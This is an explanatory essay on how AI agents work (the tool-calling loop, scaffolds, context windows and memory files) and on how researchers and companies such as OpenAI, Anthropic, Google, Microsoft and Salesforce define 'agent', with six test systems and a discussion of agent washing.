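# What counts as an AI agent, and how far agents are from working unsupervised for days

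## How an AI agent works

Engineers commonly use the term "AI agent" to mean a language model that chooses an action, has software carry it out, reads the result and chooses again, until it reaches a goal or something stops it. A language model is a program that has learned to produce text by training on a vast amount of it. People use agents to write software, answer customers, do research and run errands online.

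The term "AI agent" covers very different products. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists restaurant reservations among the small, well-defined jobs at the low end of an autonomy scale in its study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). In *Long-running Agents* (2026), the software engineer Addy Osmani applies the term to systems that keep making progress for days or weeks and resume where they left off. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reportedly reserved it in a 2024 roadmap for AI that can act for a user over several days, which would exclude a system that only books restaurants. Yet a restaurant booking and a week of work can run on the same simple mechanism.

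### One failing test, step by step

Suppose a programmer has a file, auth.ts, that handles logins, and some of its automated tests fail. (A test here is a short program that checks whether another program gives the right output.) Anthropic, in its documentation for developers, traces what its coding agent, Claude Code, might do with the instruction to fix them:

1. The software around the model bundles the instruction with some standing rules and a list of available tools, and sends everything to the model.
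2. The model replies with a request to run the tests. The software runs them and returns the output: three failures.
3. The model asks to read auth.ts and the file of tests. The software returns the contents of both.
4. The model requests a change to auth.ts and then another run of the tests. All three pass.
5. The model replies in ordinary text that it has fixed the bug. The reply contains no further request, so the loop ends.

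Each request in steps 2 to 4 is a *tool call*, a piece of text in a fixed format that names a tool and supplies its inputs, such as the command to run. The model only produces text, and the surrounding software either carries out the call or blocks it. If the call is blocked, the model receives the refusal as its result and typically tries another approach or reports that it cannot go on.

Nobody wrote this sequence of steps in advance. If the second run of the tests had turned up a new failure, the model could have asked for a different file. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software adds each result to the prompt and queries the model again until the model stops making tool calls. The core of such an agent takes very little code. *A Visual Guide to Agent Harnesses* (Grootendorst, 2026) describes a teaching version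 of about 600 lines that includes tools, memory and planning.

The stopping rule is the weak point. By default, the loop ends when the model sends a message without a tool call, even if the task is incomplete. In the example, the passing tests are some evidence that the repair worked, but an instruction such as "improve this codebase" comes with no such check. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, lists ways that agents fail, including declaring a half-finished job done, losing track of earlier decisions and drifting from the goal.

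Developers therefore add limits. They can cap the number of passes through the loop or the money spent on it. A cap of two passes would have stopped the agent in the example before it edited anything. Developers can also take the decision to stop away from the working model. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes a mode in which a second model checks a condition set by the user, such as a web page scoring at least 90 on a speed test. The second model sends the agent back to work until the condition is met or the agent runs out of attempts. A loop can also start automatically, on a timer or when a bug report arrives.

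### The model and its scaffold

Engineers call the software around the model a *scaffold* or *harness*. It assembles the prompt, runs the tools, enforces permissions and limits, and saves whatever the agent will need later, because the model itself keeps no record of what it just did. Grootendorst compares four open-source scaffolds and concludes that putting the same model in each produces four quite different agents, two mainly for coding and two closer to personal assistants, with chat connections and scheduled wake-ups.

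An engineer at Anthropic tested how much the scaffold matters by giving one model, Claude Opus 4.5, a one-sentence request for a program that makes retro video games. A single agent produced something that looked right, but the game's characters did not respond to the controls. With a scaffold that added a planning agent and a testing agent, the same model produced a playable game with some rough edges, at more than twenty times the cost. This evidence comes from one request, and the engineer who judged the results also designed the scaffold. However, Chen and colleagues report the same pattern in the wider literature. They find that the scaffold often limits the length of task an agent can complete, and that a model in a better scaffold finishes longer tasks. They consider separating the model's contribution from the scaffold's an open measurement problem. A claim that a model "can work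 for eight hours" is therefore incomplete unless it also specifies the scaffold.

Writers disagree about which parts make up the agent. Chen and colleagues use the term for the model and its prompting, and treat the scaffold as separate. Bolin at one point uses "agent" and "harness" as synonyms. Grootendorst includes both the model and the scaffold, which seems the most sensible choice because neither can repair a login file without the other.

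Scaffolds also become outdated quickly. The Anthropic engineer says that every component rests on an assumption about what the model cannot do alone. The scaffold for Opus 4.5 made the agent build its program one feature at a time. The engineer removed that requirement for the next version, Opus 4.6, because the newer model could keep a long build coherent without it.

### What the model can see

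At each pass the model works from a limited amount of text. Its *context window* is the maximum number of tokens (words or fragments of words) it can handle in one call, counting both what it reads and what it writes. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory, as distinct from the much larger body of text the model learned from. According to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, a window of 200,000 tokens holds about 500 pages. The company's current models accept up to a million tokens, or about 2,500 pages at the same rate.

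That is ample for fixing a failing test, but longer jobs fill the context window quickly because it has to hold the standing rules, the tool descriptions, each file the agent opens, the output of each command, and the model's own reasoning. Codex also sends the whole history again at every pass. If each pass adds the same amount of text, then after *n* passes the software has sent 1 + 2 + … + *n* = *n*(*n* + 1)/2 times that amount. After a hundred passes of 1,000 tokens each, the prompt is 100,000 tokens long, but the software has sent about five million tokens in total. Bolin explains that OpenAI limits the computation by starting each new prompt with an exact copy of the previous one. The servers can then reuse their earlier work, so the model's computation grows roughly in proportion to the length of the conversation.

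Reusing computation saves money but doesn't free space in the context window. As the window fills, the model also becomes less accurate at recalling and using what is in it, and a bigger window does not fix that. Scaffolds deal with these problems in two main ways. *Compaction* replaces the older part of the history with a summary so the agent can continue. The summary may omit an instruction from the first hour, so Anthropic tells developers to put lasting rules in a file that the scaffold adds to every request. A *reset* is more drastic. The scaffold clears the window and starts a fresh agent with a written handover. The Anthropic engineer found resets necessary for an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, because it tended to wrap up its work early as it approached its estimated limit, and compaction alone did not stop this. The problem largely disappeared with Opus 4.5, as did the need for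 resets.

A handover note is a simple form of memory that outlasts a session. Each new Claude Code session starts with an empty conversation, but the agent can save what it has learned in a notes file. When the next session begins, the scaffold loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of that file, whichever comes first. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a model keeps a directory of such files and opens them only as it needs them. A job can run for a week on a model that retains nothing between sessions, because each session can read the record of earlier work from these files.

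The size of a model's context window doesn't by itself determine how long a task an agent can complete. Chen and colleagues complain that researchers constantly confuse the number of steps a task needs, the amount of text a model can read at once, and whether information survives from one session to the next. An agent with a small window can complete a very long task if its scaffold summarises well, while a chatbot with an enormous window may still start every conversation with no memory of earlier ones.

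### Chatbots, workflows and scripted clicks

A plain chatbot has no tools. Given the failing tests, it could suggest a repair, but the programmer would have to do the scaffold's job by hand, pasting in the files, applying the change, running the tests and reporting the results.

A *workflow* is harder to tell from an agent, because a model may do much of its work. A workflow for the same repair might run the tests, send the failing file to a model, apply the model's correction, run the tests again and email the outcome. A programmer set the order of these steps in advance, so if the fault is in another file, the workflow can't search for it. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* defines a workflow as a system in which code written in advance directs the models and tools, and an agent as one in which the model directs its own process. Anthropic does not treat agents as the better design,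 because workflows are more predictable on well-defined tasks, agents cost more and can compound their own errors, and a single well-prepared call to a model is enough for many applications.

The line between workflows and agents is not always clear. In one design that Anthropic classes as a workflow, a central model splits a job into subtasks that the programmer did not list in advance and hands them to other models. The central model therefore chooses some of the steps, but not the overall structure. Anthropic also found that some of its customers use "agent" for fully autonomous systems and others for predefined workflows. The programmer Simon Willison, in a post also titled *Building effective agents*, objects less to the variety of definitions than to how most people who use the word seem to assume that everyone else shares their meaning.

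*Robotic process automation* involves even less choice. The software replays scripted clicks and keystrokes, for instance to copy figures from invoices into an accounting program, and needs no language model. If a supplier moves the total to another part of the invoice, the script may copy whatever is now in the old spot.

### Six test systems

Definitions of "agent" are easiest to judge on particular cases, and these six pull them in different directions:

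- **A thermostat** turns the heating on when a room gets too cold and off when it is warm enough.
- **A scripted office bot** copies invoice figures between two programs by replaying clicks that a person recorded.
- **A chatbot with web search** answers questions, and its model chooses when to look something up.
- **A coding agent that asks before acting** finds and repairs faults in software, but waits for a person's approval before each edit or command.
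- **An ordering agent** restocks a factory's parts and waits weeks for suppliers to deliver; the example comes from Prakash (2026), in *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*.
- **A research system** works on one open problem for many days, choosing its own experiments and passing notes from session to session.

A thermostat senses, acts and senses again, so it has a kind of loop, yet hardly anyone would call it an AI agent. A chatbot with web search has a model that chooses when to use the search tool, but its loop may run only once.

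### Three separate questions

Disputes over such cases often confuse three questions about a system. One is whether it is an agent, which is a question about mechanism. On the account above, a system is an agent if a model chooses the next step based on the result of the last one. By that standard, the coding agent qualifies even though it needs permission for every edit.

How much a person directs an agent depends on the setup around the model as much as on the model itself. In its 2026 study, Anthropic treats autonomy as a feature of a particular deployment, shaped by the model's behaviour, the user's supervision and the product's design. In Claude Code, for example, a user can switch between manual and automatic modes with a keyboard shortcut, while the model and the loop stay the same. In manual mode, the agent asks before editing files or running commands. In automatic mode, now the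 usual starting point, a separate classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones without asking the user.

A thermostat can run unattended all winter, so how long a system can be left alone doesn't show how capable it is. Even among language-model agents, "long" can refer to several quantities. Prakash's ordering agent works in short bursts and spends most of its weeks waiting for a manager's approval, a supplier's reply or a delivery. Anthropic also cautions against comparing the time a person would need for a task with the time a model spends running. An agent might finish a day of human work in twenty minutes, or spend all night on something a person could do in an hour.

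## What researchers mean by an agent

Computer scientists disagreed about the word "agent" long before language models could call tools. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) traces the word's first indexed use in AI to a 1973 paper on building programs out of units that act on cue. *Intelligent agents* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995) reports that Carl Hewitt, who co-wrote the 1973 paper, later said the question "what is an agent?" is embarrassing for agent researchers in the same way that "what is intelligence?" is embarrassing for the rest of the field. Wooldridge and Jennings offered a definition anyway, and later writers still cite it along with two others from the same period. The three definitions give different results for four of the six test systems.

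### Anything that perceives and acts

The broadest definition is from a textbook. In *Intelligent Agents*, Russell and Norvig (1995) count as an agent anything one could regard as using sensors to perceive its surroundings and acting on them through effectors. An effector is whatever the system acts with, such as a hand, a motor or, in software, a string of output.

A thermostat qualifies because it has a thermometer and a switch, and the definition does not require memory, learning or planning. Roli's *Intelligent agents*, a set of slides based on the book, lists thermostats alongside humans and robots. The other five test systems qualify too, and so does nearly all software. Franklin and Graesser pointed out in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (1996) that every program is an agent if receiving input counts as perceiving and producing output counts as acting.

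Russell and Norvig call the notion of an agent "a tool for analyzing systems", not a way to sort agents from non-agents. They even treat a clock as a simple agent that perceives nothing and moves its hands correctly. A later edition of *Intelligent Agents* adds that one could view a calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4", but that this would hardly help anyone understand calculators. Wooldridge and Jennings quote a similar point, that one can consistently describe a light switch as a cooperative agent that passes current whenever it believes we want it to, but that we already have a simpler explanation. We have no simpler explanation for the coding agent, since an engineer can predict its next step better from its goal and the files it has read than from billions of arithmetic operations.

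Russell and Norvig use an unusual and more demanding definition of autonomy. A system is autonomous to the extent that its own experience, rather than its designer's built-in knowledge, determines what it does. Their example of a creature without autonomy is the dung beetle, which goes through the motions of plugging its nest even if someone has taken away the ball of dung it was bringing as a plug. The scripted office bot does much the same when the layout of an invoice changes. On this definition, a thermostat that runs unattended all winter has practically no autonomy.

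### What separates an agent from a program

Franklin and Graesser wanted a definition that separates agents from everything else, which Russell and Norvig had declined to give. They reviewed ten published definitions and suspected that each was based on the examples its author had in mind, as they admitted their own was. They define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it, and acts on it over time "in pursuit of its own agenda". Its actions must also affect what it senses later.

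Two of these conditions exclude most software. The system's output must change its later input, and the system must keep running over time. A payroll program typically fails both. Paying salaries doesn't normally change what the program reads next, and after one run it "goes into a coma" until someone calls it again. Programs that do the same task can differ in whether they count as agents. Franklin and Graesser think an ordinary spell checker is usually not an agent, but one that corrects errors as a person types might well be.

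A thermostat meets both conditions, because the heat it turns on changes the temperature it reads next and it never stops running. Franklin and Graesser accept this, noting that "strange things sometimes happen at the extremes". Their conditions cover how a system connects to its surroundings but not how it selects an action, so a device with one sensor and one fixed rule can meet them.

The scripted office bot fails for the same reasons as the payroll program. The coding agent passes, since each edit changes the output of the next test run. The chatbot with web search is harder to classify. Its query determines what it reads next, but Franklin and Graesser also say that an agent needs nobody to feed it input or make use of its output, and the chatbot depends on a person for both. The ordering agent probably passes. It is inactive for weeks at a time, much like the payroll program between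 runs, but it then continues the same job, and its earlier orders have changed the stock it now checks.

Franklin and Graesser add that a system is an agent only relative to some environment. A robot whose only sensors are cameras stops being an agent in the dark. By the same reasoning, a language model can be an agent inside a scaffold with tools but not in a plain chat window.

### Four properties

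Wooldridge and Jennings set a higher bar with what they call the weak notion of agency. It has four parts:

- *Autonomy*: the system operates "without the direct intervention of humans or others" and has some control over its actions and internal state.
- *Social ability*: it interacts with other agents, and possibly with people, through some kind of communication language.
- *Reactivity*: it perceives its environment and responds to changes in good time.
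- *Pro-activeness*: it pursues goals by taking the initiative, and does not merely respond.

They also describe a stronger notion, common among AI researchers, which adds concepts usually reserved for people, such as belief, intention and obligation.

The thermostat fails the weak notion because it has no language and takes no initiative. The office bot fails because it doesn't notice changes, and the chatbot fails because, although it converses, it waits for questions. The coding agent is harder to classify because a person intervenes before every edit. On a strict reading, it isn't an agent because it lacks autonomy, but switching it to automatic mode would make it one. This is a good reason to keep autonomy out of the definition.

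| Test system | Russell and Norvig | Franklin and Graesser | Wooldridge and Jennings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes | No |
| Scripted office bot | Yes | No | No |
| Chatbot with web search | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Coding agent that asks first | Yes | Yes | Not on a strict reading |
| Ordering agent | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Research system | Yes | Yes | Yes, if its reports to people count as social ability |

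Except for the thermostat, these verdicts apply the definitions to systems that do not appear in the original sources. Only the ordering agent and the research system meet all three definitions. They are also the only two that work for days or weeks, although none of the definitions sets a minimum duration.

### Four scales in place of a verdict

Later researchers have mostly asked how much of an agent a system is. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare seven definitions, including Russell and Norvig's and Franklin and Graesser's, and derive four properties from them. They rate a system from 0 to 5 on each property and call the set of ratings its agentic profile.

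*Autonomy* is the capacity to act without outside direction, and its scale is adapted from the one for self-driving cars. *Efficacy* is the power to affect an environment. *Goal complexity* is 0 for a system with no goal, 1 for one that pursues a single goal directly, 3 for one that breaks a goal into subgoals, 4 for one that balances and sequences many subgoals, and 5 for one that generates new goals without limit. *Generality* runs from 1 for a single speciality, such as one game, to 5 for the full range of human cognitive tasks.

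Efficacy is the only one that they build from two ingredients. They grade a system's causal impact as constrained, intermediate or comprehensive, and its environment as simulated, mediated (the system affects the world only through people) or physical. A table then gives the rating. If *c* is the grade of impact and *v* the grade of environment, each numbered from 1 to 3, every entry in the table fits the rule

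*efficacy* = *c* + *v* − 1,

except that a system that can only observe gets 0. One step up in impact therefore counts exactly as much as one step up in environment. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call this initial guidance and say the weights may need to change.

They profile AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go; the original ChatGPT, which ran GPT-3.5; Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model given tools; and Waymo's driverless car. The last two rows of the table below apply their scales to two of the test systems.

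| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| *Thermostat* | 1 or 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| *Coding agent that asks first* | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

The coding agent gets 2 for autonomy because a person has to stay engaged throughout. Its impact is intermediate because its edits last, and its environment is mediated because those edits take effect only if a person approves them. Its efficacy is therefore 2 + 2 − 1 = 3. It can pursue many subgoals at once, but only within one family of tasks.

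The thermostat's ratings are odder. Its impact is constrained but its environment is physical, so its efficacy is 1 + 3 − 1 = 3, the same as the coding agent's and two levels above AlphaGo's. Its autonomy could be level 1 or level 5, depending on which tasks one counts. A level 1 system performs a single automated task and does everything else under supervision, while a level 5 system performs all its tasks unsupervised. The thermostat fits both descriptions because it has only one task.

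The thermostat and the coding agent therefore differ clearly in goal complexity and, to a lesser extent, in generality. The 1990s definitions that admit a thermostat left out these properties. The efficacy scale doesn't clearly separate the two systems, which is a problem because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel intend it as a rough guide to risk, and few people would supervise a thermostat and a coding agent equally closely. The scale also has no obvious place for the coding agent in automatic mode. An agent that deletes a company's customer records without asking acts directly rather than through people, but it doesn't touch a physical object.

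### A threshold with five dimensions

Bent combines a scale with an entry test. To count as an agent, a system must have a lasting and measurable effect on its environment, pursue goals that adapt to circumstances through several planned steps, and keep some representation of the state of its environment between interactions.

Systems that pass then receive a level (threshold, intermediate or advanced) on each of five dimensions: environmental interaction, goal-directed behaviour, temporal coherence, learning and adaptation, and autonomy. Temporal coherence, which Bent added to earlier schemes, is the ability to operate consistently over time using memory. Bent's example at the threshold level is a smart home system that remembers recent preferences, and the advanced example is a research system that can connect an approach that failed months ago with a recent success.

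The thermostat and the office bot fail Bent's test because they do not plan. The chatbot with web search probably fails too, since looking something up makes no lasting change to the world. The coding agent passes as long as its scaffold keeps a record of its work. It can ask permission for every edit and still pass, because Bent treats autonomy as a matter of degree rather than a requirement. Treating autonomy this way is a clear improvement on Wooldridge and Jennings. The ordering agent and the research system also pass.

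Bent's examples, however, make the threshold hard to apply. Bent excludes static expert systems (programs that answer questions from fixed rules) partly because they cannot learn, but learning is not one of the three requirements. A robot vacuum cleaner passes, even though Bent says it "cannot improve its performance over time through experience". The smart home system is little different from a thermostat with a memory. Bent also places basic classification systems below the threshold, yet uses a document classifier that engineers retrain from time to time to illustrate the lowest level of learning among systems that pass.

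### Measuring the dimensions

A scale is useful for comparing systems only if different people would give the same system the same rating. Bent's ratings were illustrative, but *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) collects published measures for each of the five dimensions, some of which are simple and informative. For a robot finding its way through a building, one measure of environmental interaction multiplies success (1 or 0) by the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route taken. A robot that reaches the right room by a path twice as long as necessary scores 0.5. The *loop rate*, which the paper puts under learning and adaptation, is 1 minus the ratio of distinct states or actions to total steps. An agent that takes 100 steps but reaches only 40 distinct states has a loop rate of 0.6, which suggests that it is repeating itself.

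Other measures capture something other than the dimension they are listed under. The goal completion rate, listed under goal-directed behaviour, is the percentage of tasks a system finishes successfully. An office bot that copies every invoice correctly would score 100% without planning anything. The human intervention rate, listed under autonomy, is the share of tasks in which a supervisor has to step in, including for manual approvals. The coding agent would do badly on it however good its work, because someone set it up to ask for approval. Both measures are useful to a manager, but neither distinguishes an agent from a reliable script.

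One formula has a more basic fault. To measure whether an agent gets the same result every time, Lassiter and Bent reproduce a consistency score from another paper. Researchers run a task *K* times, let *p* be the share of runs that succeed and *s*² the sample variance of the results, and compute

1 − *s*² / (*p*(1 − *p*)),

leaving aside a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. But when each run either succeeds or fails, *s*² always equals *p*(1 − *p*) × *K*/(*K* − 1). Unless every run has the same result, the score is therefore always −1/(*K* − 1). With five runs, an agent that succeeds four times and an agent that succeeds three times both score −0.25. As printed, the formula can tell perfect consistency from everything else, but it cannot measure degrees of it.

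Lassiter and Bent acknowledge that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels of generality depend on whether an agent has "mastered" a task, without specifying how accurate it must be or how often. They also call for new tests of state awareness and memory. Such tests are important for judging how long agents can work alone, because an agent that runs for days must keep track of what it has done. One of their measures of temporal coherence is the distance between a system's current internal state and a reference state, but customers of commercial models usually can't inspect either.

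### Does the word need redefining?

Bent's case for a new definition has three premises:

1. People use "agent" in conflicting ways.
2. The conflict damages the evaluation of AI systems, communication about them and, eventually, policy.
3. A minimum threshold combined with graded dimensions would repair the damage.

Researchers use the term "agent" in different ways. Bent cites two papers from the same AI conference. In one, "agents" are language models that make medical decisions together, and in the other, agents learn games such as hide-and-seek by trial and error. Lassiter and Bent found that a textbook and a research article, both from 2026, still define the term differently, and they note that leading AI companies also stress different properties. The OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026) compares existing definitions and reports both shared traits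 and differences.

The disagreement over the test systems is more than a difference of emphasis. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel find autonomy in all seven definitions they compare, but only by counting Russell and Norvig's bare "acting" as autonomous action, and a thermostat acts in that sense too.

Bent's evidence for the second premise, that differing usage now does harm, is much weaker. Different usage does no harm by itself. Wooldridge and Jennings thought it hardly mattered if people were building useful things, though they warned that "agent" could become a "noise" term. Bent points to benchmarks that test the components of agency without defining an agent. That makes scores hard to compare, but researchers can repeat an experiment without agreeing on a definition, as long as the original paper describes the model, the scaffold and the tasks. Bent cites no replication that failed because of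 the definition.

On communication, Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study in which users hesitated to give an agent instructions because they did not know how far it would go in carrying them out. This is a real problem, but a definition of "agent" would not have told those users what their product would do. On policy, Bent mostly makes a prediction. The main example is an advocacy group's definition that people working in policy have already cited, from which Bent infers that policies "may be developed using obsolete or incomplete definitions". The worry is still reasonable. A law regulating "agents" would cover central heating if a court used Russell and Norvig's definition, and a company could escape the law by adding an approval button if the court strictly followed Wooldridge and Jennings.

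Bent considers several objections to the third premise. Some researchers, including the AI developer Andrew Ng, prefer an inclusive definition, and a stricter one might discourage unusual work. Bent answers that the term's current breadth already hinders discussion and that a scale leaves room for variety. Another objection is that five dimensions cannot capture everything that matters about a complicated system. Bent replies that researchers can add more, which is true, but each addition makes older profiles harder to compare with newer ones.

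A harder objection is that a good profile makes the threshold unnecessary. Once a hospital knows that a system can change patient records, keeps its memory for months and asks a doctor before each change, it learns nothing more from being told that the system is an agent. The best reply is that some decisions require a yes or no, because a benchmark has to accept or reject an entry and a law has to apply or not. Even Kasirzadeh and Gabriel set a minimum, since they say that an entity with no goal, or with no influence on its environment, is not an agent.

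But a law can set its cut-off on whichever property creates the risk, such as the power to spend money without approval, and never use the word "agent". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recommend something close to this, with oversight that depends on a system's autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Their minimum for an agent also differs from Bent's. They give ChatGPT-3.5 an efficacy of 2 because it influences people through its answers, whereas Bent excludes simple chatbots for lack of impact. Readers who adopt either threshold still need to know which one another writer is using. The graded dimensions are the most useful part of Bent's proposal, and they would be just as useful without the threshold.

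Finally, people may ignore the proposal. Bent does not want to enforce it and expects researchers to adopt it because it helps them describe their work. That is plausible, since researchers gain from precise comparisons, although the 2026 survey still opens by stating that the term has no standard definition. Companies are less likely to adopt it, because a seller whose product falls just short of the threshold has good reason to keep calling it an agent. A profile can still help buyers. Almost any vendor can claim that its product is an agent, but a buyer can check in a trial whether the product can issue refunds without approval or remember a customer's complaint a month later.

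## What companies sell as agents

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Salesforce (which makes software for sales and customer service) all sell products they call agents, and each explains the word on its website. All five explanations require an agent to use some form of AI, which rules out the thermostat and the scripted office bot. The companies disagree about whether a chatbot can be an agent and how much an agent must do without a person, and some also contradict themselves.

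### Five companies' definitions

OpenAI defines agents differently for different readers. Its *A practical guide to building agents*, written for product and engineering teams, defines them as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". A language model has to manage the steps, recognise when the job is complete, and choose among tools that gather information or take action. The guide excludes applications that contain a model but don't let it control the steps, such as simple chatbots. However, the guide's first sample agent only talks to users about the weather, with a single tool for looking it up.

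OpenAI's *Building agents*, a course for developers, defines an agent as a system with instructions, guardrails (rules about what the system must not do) and tools for acting on the user's behalf. The definition does not require the system to work independently. It covers systems that are connected to other systems and act on the user's input, but not those that only answer questions. One example is a support agent that makes suggestions for a person to accept or reject. By contrast, OpenAI's guide for managers, *A business leader's guide to working with agents*, describes an agent as a system that plans, decides and acts independently and can complete complex tasks.

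OpenAI's products have not always worked as independently as the company's description of agents suggests. When OpenAI launched Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, in January 2025, chief executive Sam Altman said of agents, "You give them a task and they go off and do it." Willison, who collects definitions of "agent", noted that Operator frequently stopped to ask for confirmation. OpenAI's demonstration team took over from Operator to enter the credit card details.

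Anthropic's definition of an agent depends more on who chooses the steps than on whether a person is watching. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) keeps Anthropic's earlier test, that the model directs its own process, and allows the agent to pause when it needs to check with a person. In its example, an agent is submitting receipts from a business trip when the expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly limit. The agent might notice that it doesn't know the limit and ask whether it should look up the expenses policy. It is still an agent if its instructions require confirmation before it submits anything.

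Anthropic also uses the looser term "agentic systems" for both workflows and agents in *Building effective agents*, so an "agentic" product need not contain an agent. Its study of autonomy used a looser definition of an agent, counting any AI system with tools that let it take actions, partly because Anthropic could see little of how its customers had built their software.

Google Cloud's *What is an AI agent?* requires an agent to have reasoning, planning, memory, and enough autonomy to make decisions, learn and adapt. It distinguishes agents, which take the initiative, from assistants, which respond to requests and leave the decisions to the user, and from bots, which follow set rules. But it also calls assistants a type of agent, and includes "chit chat" among the things conversational agents do.

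Microsoft uses the word "agent" most broadly. According to its *AI agents that help run your business*, agents range from "simple prompt-and-response agents" to fully autonomous ones that complete entire workflows. Microsoft's *Copilot and AI agents* explains that prompt-and-response agents, such as chatbots, answer each request using predefined rules and the data they can access. Microsoft therefore doesn't require an agent to work independently or to have a model that chooses its own steps. The trade publication Techzine objected that Microsoft was stretching the definition when it applied the term to a meeting summariser and to an interpreter that can mimic a speaker's voice. Techzine considered autonomy essential, but acknowledged that Microsoft also offered agents that start work without a prompt.

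Duraipandian's *What Are AI Agents?*, written for Salesforce, defines an agent as an AI system that can understand and respond to customer enquiries without human intervention. This definition fits Salesforce's business, but taken literally it would include a shop's chatbot and exclude the research system, which has no customers. Duraipandian contrasts agents with chatbots, which follow scripts, but later writes that many customer service chatbots are agents.

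Duraipandian's *What are Salesforce AI Agents?* gives another definition of an agent, as a program that works towards a goal "without constant human help". One of its examples reorders supplies when they run low, much like the ordering agent among the test systems. Salesforce is also inconsistent about copilots, which are assistants that work alongside a user. In one place it classes them as "assistive agents", and in another it contrasts them with agents because they rely on human requests.

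### A model using tools in a loop

Programmers have a much shorter definition. Willison, who still found the word "infuriatingly vague" in August 2025, accepted it a month later. Willison (2025), in *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, settled on this: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." (LLM stands for large language model.) Almost the same wording appears in a guide from March 2026, Willison's *What is agentic engineering?*

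This definition describes a mechanism that an engineer can inspect. It doesn't specify how well an agent must work or how much supervision it needs. It can also help put grander descriptions in plain terms. When the French AI company Mistral announced agents that were "autonomous systems" able to plan and take actions towards goals, Willison described them as a set of standing instructions plus some tools running in a loop.

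A reader commenting on Willison's newsletter pointed out that the short definition also covers modern chatbots, since ChatGPT will run tools in a loop if someone asks it to recommend restaurants in a city. The same chatbot can therefore be an agent for one question and not for the next. Engineers can accept this because they mainly need to know how a system works. It is a bigger problem for buyers, because the definition covers both a chatbot that can only search the web and a program that can spend a company's money.

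Other people use "agent" to mean something closer to an employee. In October 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said that agents would take about a decade. He meant something like an intern one might hire, who would remember what you said and could use a computer competently. Willison, who had accepted 2025 as the year of agents the day before Karpathy's remark, agreed that replacements for human workers would not arrive that year, but replied that coding agents good at running tools in a loop had already arrived. The employee-like sense is much older than language models. In 1984 Steve Jobs predicted that computers would become "agents", as if a little person inside the box were anticipating what you want, and he expected the idea to mature by the early 1990s.

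Sellers benefit when buyers hear the employee-like sense and the product meets only the short definition. Duraipandian, for example, calls agents "digital workers".

### The verdicts on the test systems

The definitions mostly agree on four of the six test systems and disagree on the other two. The thermostat and the office bot don't count as agents because they contain no AI. The ordering agent and the research system do count, except under Salesforce's customer-service definition.

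| Definition | Main requirement | Chatbot with web search | Coding agent that asks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, for product teams | Independence, a model managing the steps, tools | Unclear | Doubtful on a strict reading |
| OpenAI, for developers | Tools for acting on the user's behalf | No, if it only answers questions | Yes |
| Anthropic | A model that directs its own process and tools | Yes, when it plans and repeats its searches | Yes |
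| Google Cloud | Reasoning, planning, memory, some autonomy | An assistant, and so both yes and no | An assistant, and so both yes and no |
| Microsoft | An AI program that helps with tasks | Yes | Yes |
| Duraipandian, for Salesforce | Work without human intervention, or without constant help | Yes, if it serves customers | Doubtful |
| Willison | A model running tools in a loop towards a goal | Yes, when it searches in a loop | Yes |

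Companies' definitions of an agent disagree about products that people buy, whereas the academic definitions of the 1990s disagreed about whether a thermostat counted. Coding agents are a clear example, because a definition that required independence would exclude a large share of the systems already in use. In its study of autonomy, Anthropic estimated that a person was involved in some way in 73% of the tool calls made through its service for developers.

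*Lost in Definition*, a policy brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, found a similar pattern in a wider comparison. It checked companies' definitions for seven features: autonomy, a language model, learning, memory, planning, collaboration and perception. Autonomy was the only feature they all required, but the companies meant different things by it. IBM and Amazon's cloud business count simple systems that follow strict rules as the most basic agents on a spectrum. IBM and OpenAI exclude chatbots, while the consultancy McKinsey suggests that anyone who has asked a model for a sonnet has used "a rudimentary version" of an agent.

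### Agent washing

The research and advisory company Gartner (2025) uses the term "agent washing" for rebranding existing products, such as assistants, chatbots and robotic process automation, "without substantial agentic capabilities". A supplier would be agent washing if it renamed the scripted office bot an "invoice agent" without changing how it worked.

In the same announcement, from June 2025, Gartner estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling agentic AI were "real", which is at most 6.5% if "thousands" means at least 2,000. News outlets such as the Cyprus Mail repeated the figure, but it can't be checked because the announcement included no list of the 130, no test for being real and no exact total of sellers. Gartner also reported a poll of 3,412 webinar attendees, but it covered their organisations' investments in agentic AI (19% had invested significantly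 and 42% conservatively), not what the products could do.

Gartner also earns money from companies that are unsure what to buy, and its announcement promoted a series of conferences and a client report on avoiding failure with agentic AI. That doesn't make the estimate wrong, and Gartner has reasons to be enthusiastic about agents as well as to warn about them, since it advises companies on how to adopt them. But the estimate deserves little weight without a method. Agent washing itself is easier to believe in, because vendors' own definitions are loose enough to allow it.

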